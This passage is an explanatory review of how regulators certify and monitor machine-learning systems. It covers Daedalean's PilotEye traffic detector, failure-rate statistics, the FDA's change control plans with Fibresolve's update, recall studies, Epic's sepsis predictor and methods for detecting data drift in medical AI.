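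It apparently did not, as neither regulator seems to have announced a certificate by early October 2026, and EASA's September overview mentions no approved learned system. When the defence company Destinus (2026) completed its purchase of Daedalean in January, its press release called Daedalean's technologies "certified" but named no certificate. An unannounced approval is possible but unlikely, because both companies would want to advertise the product as the first of its kind.

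Runway-overrun alerting was another candidate for the first approval, and Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected it to come before traffic detection. EASA certified such a system for Embraer's E2 jets in July 2026. But Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) describes it as an energy-based system that calculates landing performance, and the description doesn't suggest that any part of it uses machine learning.

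PilotEye's developers want approval at design assurance level C, the middle of five levels. For airliners, this level applies to systems whose failure would be "major", meaning that it would noticeably reduce safety margins but should not destroy the aircraft. Such failures may happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limits for light aircraft vary by class.

Public evidence on PilotEye is limited. According to AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, the system had passed two of the regulators' four audits by the autumn of 2025, and the third had been due to begin that summer. In conventional software projects, these audits cover, in order, planning, development, verification and the final product, so the regulators had probably not yet judged the finished test results. Gouverneur says Daedalean gathers data over different regions of Europe and the United States and verifies the network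 on a separate dataset. SourceHere, a vendor's page, reports more than 1,200 hours of flight testing for the helicopter version, as well as simulation, but gives no rate of missed aircraft or false alarms.

Daedalean also emphasises that the network stays fixed in flight and always gives the same output for the same image. Engineers can therefore repeat tests and reproduce any failure they find. But the output can still be wrong, and because a glider never looks exactly the same twice, the network may give a different result for a slightly different image.

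If PilotEye misses an aircraft, the fallback is the pilot and any other traffic equipment on board, most of which relies on signals from the other aircraft. If the missed aircraft is a glider that transmits nothing, the pilot has to spot it by eye, and haze or low sun can hinder the pilot and the camera at once. A pilot who trusts the alerts may also look outside less. PilotEye can still be a large improvement over an unaided pilot, but its benefit depends on how pilots behave with it, which tests of the network alone cannot measure.

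### The 2025 aim

EASA's 2020 roadmap aimed for first approvals by 2025, as Silva Neto and colleagues note. Lopez (2021) questioned that date in *Certification of AI systems by 2025*, asking whether it was "utopia or reality". EASA published its guidance in concept papers in December 2021 and March 2024. In October 2024, Soudain said the framework was ready for a Level 1 certification in 2025, according to Dubois (2024) in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*. But the approval did not come in time, even for an advisory system whose makers had helped EASA develop the method.

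It is unclear how much of the delay machine learning caused. New avionics often take years to certify, and PilotEye was the first test of the new concepts for both regulators. Destinus also plans to use Daedalean's technology in interceptors and cruise missiles, and has put Gouverneur in charge of military programmes. Military customers do not need a civil certificate, so getting one may have become less urgent.

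### Diligence and failure rates

Aviation relies on demanding process requirements because testing alone cannot confirm the low failure rates that critical avionics need. This approach has produced good results. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) states that no commercial aircraft crash on record resulted from a failure in software certified under DO-178. That claim excludes crashes caused by faulty software requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software largely followed its requirements, which were dangerous.

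Critics answer that a developer can meet every objective and still have a network that fails too often. *Bounding the Black Box* faults current AI rules for having no verifiable risk thresholds and calls for statistical certification. It presents DO-178 as the better model, although that standard does not assign a failure rate to software either. DO-178 does have decades of service experience with code that people wrote and could inspect. Learning assurance has no such record yet, so nobody knows whether networks that meet its objectives fail less often than others. EASA's guidance already covers generalisation, representative data and robustness, but the agency has had to fund research, in a project called MLEAP, into practical methods for assessing them.

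The number of failure-free hours needed depends on the system's criticality. Even if the 1,200 test hours had passed without a dangerous failure, the 3/n rule would only put the rate of such failures below one in 400 hours. Supporting a limit of one in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which a thousand light aircraft flying 300 hours a year would accumulate in a year. At level A, where the limit for airliners is one in a billion hours, the same fleet would need 10,000 years.

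For an advisory system like PilotEye, a regulator can therefore approve the process first and check the failure rate in service, and Soudain expects continuous safety assessment after approval. The check works only if someone records the system's misses, but a pilot who neither saw a glider nor got an alert about it won't know there was a miss to report.

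## Lifecycle assurance after release: medical devices that change

A network that detects aircraft may work for years without an update, because aircraft look much the same from one year to the next. The maker of a network that reads medical scans will usually want to retrain it on newer data as scanners, patients and guidelines change. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally judged a device at one point in time and expected it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

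### How an unchanged detector gets worse

Suppose a network flags 90% of patients who have pneumonia (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those who do not (its specificity). During a winter epidemic, 200 of every 1,000 patients X-rayed have pneumonia. The network flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800, so its positive predictive value, the share of its positive results that are correct, is 69%. In summer, 20 of every 1,000 do. The network flags 18 of them and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980, so its positive predictive value falls to 16%.

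In general, with sensitivity s, specificity c and a share π of patients who have the disease,

positive predictive value = sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

The network and the X-rays of sick patients are the same in both seasons. Only the share of patients who are sick has changed, which statisticians call label shift. A doctor who learned in winter to trust a positive result would be wrong to trust one in summer.

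Other changes affect the network's accuracy. A new scanner changes the images, and a network that relies on wrong cues, such as letter markers on X-rays, can fail when those cues change. New guidelines can change which diagnosis counts as correct. *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury* (2017), by Davis and colleagues, reports a gradual decline. They built seven kinds of model from the records of US veterans' hospitals and tested them on records from the following nine years. The models still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk.

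### What a change control plan allows

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If a later change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker normally has to apply again. This discourages frequent retraining, even when it would help patients.

In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which the maker submits for approval in advance. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper for surgeons, lists three parts of the plan. The description of modifications states what may change. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will carry out and test each change, and the criteria for accepting it. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks.

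The maker then needs no new application to release any update that follows the plan. The testing matters because an update can introduce new faults or fail to correct an existing one. NHTSA is still investigating that possibility with Waymo's school-bus fix.

### Fibresolve's plan and its first update

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, analyses CT scans of the lungs. It helps specialists diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs, before they resort to invasive tests such as a biopsy. The software labels each scan either "suggestive of IPF" or "inconclusive".

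The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, with reservations. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes only a "small probable benefit". The 300 test patients had their scans between 2005 and 2018, so the results might not hold for modern scanners, and guidelines for diagnosing the disease had since changed. The FDA also disagreed with the study's criteria for success, which favoured the software. Imvaria compared the software's sensitivity with that of an expert panel, which had to apply a strict definition and found only 13% of the IPF cases. But it compared specificity with a fixed 80%, well below the panel's 96%. The FDA required a further study on modern scans after release.

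On 7 November 2025 the FDA cleared a change control plan for Imvaria's Fibresolve. The plan permits three changes: a new model architecture, new training data, and additional inputs such as age, sex and lung function (FDA, 2025). For each one, Imvaria must repeat the kind of statistical tests it used for the original device and show that the new version performs no worse.

Imvaria's researchers and a co-author describe the first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026). They write that the plan was part of the original authorisation, but the FDA's documents show that Imvaria added it in 2025. Version 2 combines the old network with a new one that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those data are missing, the software uses version 1. The researchers ran both versions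 on the same 300 patients, with these results.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF correctly flagged, of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Other patients correctly not flagged, of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

The protocol required evidence that neither sensitivity nor specificity had dropped by more than 10 percentage points. Sensitivity rose by an estimated 3.6 points (95% confidence interval: a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 9.1), so version 2 passed easily on that measure. The 10-point margin alone is generous, since a version that detected only 30 of the 83 IPF patients could probably have passed too. But the researchers also tested whether sensitivity was above 30%, and passing that test with 83 patients requires about 33 correct detections.

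The versions disagreed on only ten patients. The published totals imply that version 2 was correct for eight of them, which is too few to establish that it is better. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call the improvement modest and not statistically significant.

A more serious weakness is that the update passed its test on the same old scans that had worried the FDA. The comparison is good evidence that version 2 would have done about as well as version 1 on patients from 2005 to 2018, but no new evidence about today's scanners. If Imvaria keeps testing new versions on these 300 patients, it may also choose a version that happens to suit those patients.

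A clinic's patients may also differ from those in the test group. In the test group, 28% had IPF, and 59% of version 2's positive results were correct. In a clinic where 10% of patients have IPF, only 29% of positive results would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

### Rules and uptake in late 2026

The FDA finalised its guidance on change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists equivalent guidance for all medical devices among the agency's priorities for 2026. *From Bench to Bedside* describes a 2025 draft on the whole life of AI devices, which also covers plans to detect data drift after release.

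Few makers have used the option so far, though researchers disagree on how few. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among 168 devices in 2024 alone, or 16.7%, and the preprint *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 22 for radiology devices in 2025. These last two counts total 50, more than the 43 reported for all three years, so at least one count is wrong or uses a different definition. Conflicts between the FDA's database and its device summaries had to be resolved for nine of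 the 34 radiology devices examined in the preprint, which may explain part of the disagreement.

In Europe, the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor how those systems perform after release. The revised start date is 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The Act exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider defined them in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A proposed reform of EU medical device law would also introduce change control plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that these plans cover only changes the maker can foresee, and that makers of innovative devices often cannot foresee them.

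### Recalls and clinical validation

If too little testing before release leads to faults later, recalls should be more common among devices without clinical validation. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for this pattern in 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared. By November 2024, makers had recalled 60 of them in 182 recall events, 109 of which involved diagnostic or measurement errors. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

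The researchers adjusted for company type, clearance period and medical specialty, but not for how widely hospitals used each device. Wider use gives a device's maker more chances to discover a fault, which may partly explain why publicly traded companies had 53% of the devices but 92% of the recalls. The study also relies on the FDA's public summaries, which may omit validation that a company carried out. The Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers.

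About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all 510(k) devices. Part of that difference may be because many AI devices are recent. A device cleared in 2023, for example, could not have had a recall in its third year by the time of the study.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026), measured the time from authorisation to recall, which deals better with recent devices. Makers recalled 43 of the 903 devices it followed. Devices with missing information on clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with published studies, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes both no difference and a large one. The two studies cover many of the same devices, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Together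 they make a link between missing validation and recalls plausible, but its size remains very uncertain.

Recalls also miss gradual failures. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after release, notes that a slow loss of accuracy is not a reportable event, so it never enters the FDA's database of adverse events. A lack of recalls may therefore mean only that nobody checked whether the device was still working well.

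### The Epic sepsis predictor

A sepsis predictor from Epic, a maker of electronic health records, is the best-known case of a widely used model that disappointed in independent testing. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save the patient. Hundreds of American hospitals had the predictor, which the FDA had not reviewed.

Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Across 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis, the model had an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and guessing gives 0.5. The model would have raised alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. It identified only 183 patients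 with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

Epic disputed the findings, but in October 2022 STAT reported that the company had overhauled the model. Epic changed its definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), another Michigan study, suggested why the original had looked better in some tests. The model's AUC was 0.87 with predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 with only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 with only those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The model was apparently picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so those predictions gave no useful early warning. Neither study needed a new trial on patients, so Epic or its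 customers could have found these weaknesses in stored records much earlier.

### How hospitals and makers can monitor drift

The fastest check compares incoming data with the test data. One common measure, the population stability index, is the sum of (a − e) × ln(a/e) over all categories, where e is a category's share of cases during testing and a is its share now. For example, Siemens scanners produced 82% of the thin-slice scans in Fibresolve's test. If they produce half of the scans at a hospital, and all other makes are grouped into one category, the index is about 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a large shift.

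A shift in the inputs may or may not harm patients. Fibresolve's specificity was 93% on scans with slices of about 1.5 to 3 mm and 68% on thinner ones, so a hospital that switched to thinner slices might get many more false positives. But the two groups had only 42 and 55 patients, so the true difference could be much smaller.

Monitors can also track how often the model gives a positive result. A sudden rise may mean that the model has deteriorated or that more patients are ill. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the Michigan hospital switched off Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020 because the pandemic had caused too many spurious ones. Staff noticed that failure because it was abrupt and produced more alerts, but a model that slowly began to miss patients would be much harder to notice.

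Measuring accuracy directly requires the correct diagnosis, which often arrives late. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in Fibresolve's sensitivity from 45% to 35%, a hospital would need about 150 patients with confirmed IPF, or about 540 scans if 28% of patients have the disease. At ten scans a week, collecting them would take about a year. Waiting for the diagnoses could add months, since the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis in Fibresolve's test group was seven months.

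Some patients never get a confirmed diagnosis. If doctors order a biopsy only after a positive result, the hospital learns about the model's false alarms but not about the patients it missed.

Treatment distorts the record further. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without prompt treatment, and a model flags 80 of them along with 80 others. If prompt treatment prevents sepsis in half of the 80, the records will show 160 alerts and only 40 cases among them. The share of correct alerts will appear to be 25% instead of 50%, and the sensitivity 67% instead of 80%. A model retrained on these records would underestimate the risk for such patients. Monitors can reduce the distortion by recording who received treatment, or by withholding alerts from a random group of patients, but withholding alerts is hard to justify once doctors believe they work.

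Experiments on drift detection have had mixed results. In *Empirical Data Drift Detection Experiments on Real-World Medical Imaging Data* (2024), Kore and colleagues used chest X-rays from before and during the arrival of COVID-19. Tracking a classifier's performance was a poor way to detect that the images had changed. Methods that examined the images could detect the change, but their success depended heavily on the number of images and the mix of patients. The study only measured detection, so a hospital would still have to show that detecting drift improves care.

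Makers disclose little about how they monitor their devices. A 2024 review of 692 FDA-authorised AI devices by Muralidharan and colleagues found that only 9% of the public documents included a prospective study for surveillance after release. None of the summaries for the 34 radiology devices with change control plans described continuous performance monitoring or a threshold that would trigger retraining. Makers may have given the FDA such details in confidence, but hospitals cannot use them to decide when to stop trusting a device.

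### More evidence before release, or more monitoring after it?

In October 2025 the radiology AI company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to rely more on monitoring. Under its proposal, described in AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, companies with an earlier clearance could release certain new products without another 510(k) application if they accepted study requirements after release. FDA reviewers have a considerable workload, since the agency cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

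The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products, not just improvements to existing ones, and that most imaging models have been developed on past data without prospective trials. A company's earlier success is weak evidence about a product with a different architecture and training data. The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Its reasons included varying device performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after release, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

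In Optometry Times (2025), Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the 2025 recall study, calls for either proper human studies before release or "approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work." An expiry date would put pressure on a company like Imvaria to finish the study it owes the FDA. But it could also force a useful device off the market because a slow disease had not yet produced enough confirmed diagnoses.

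A test on one hospital's stored records exposed the sepsis predictor's weakness without putting anyone at risk, which supports gathering evidence before release. The pandemic shows why monitoring is also useful, since no earlier test could have included COVID-19 patients. But monitoring is a poor substitute for testing before release when it takes a year and a half to confirm that a device misses too many people, because those people have already received its results by then.

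The FDA may nevertheless accept more of this risk for generative AI, whose open-ended answers are hard to test in advance. In a discussion paper issued on 18 August, the FDA (2026) asks whether it should tolerate greater uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the devices under discussion range from those that only report a risk score to those that could prescribe medication on their own, and comments are due by 19 October 2026.
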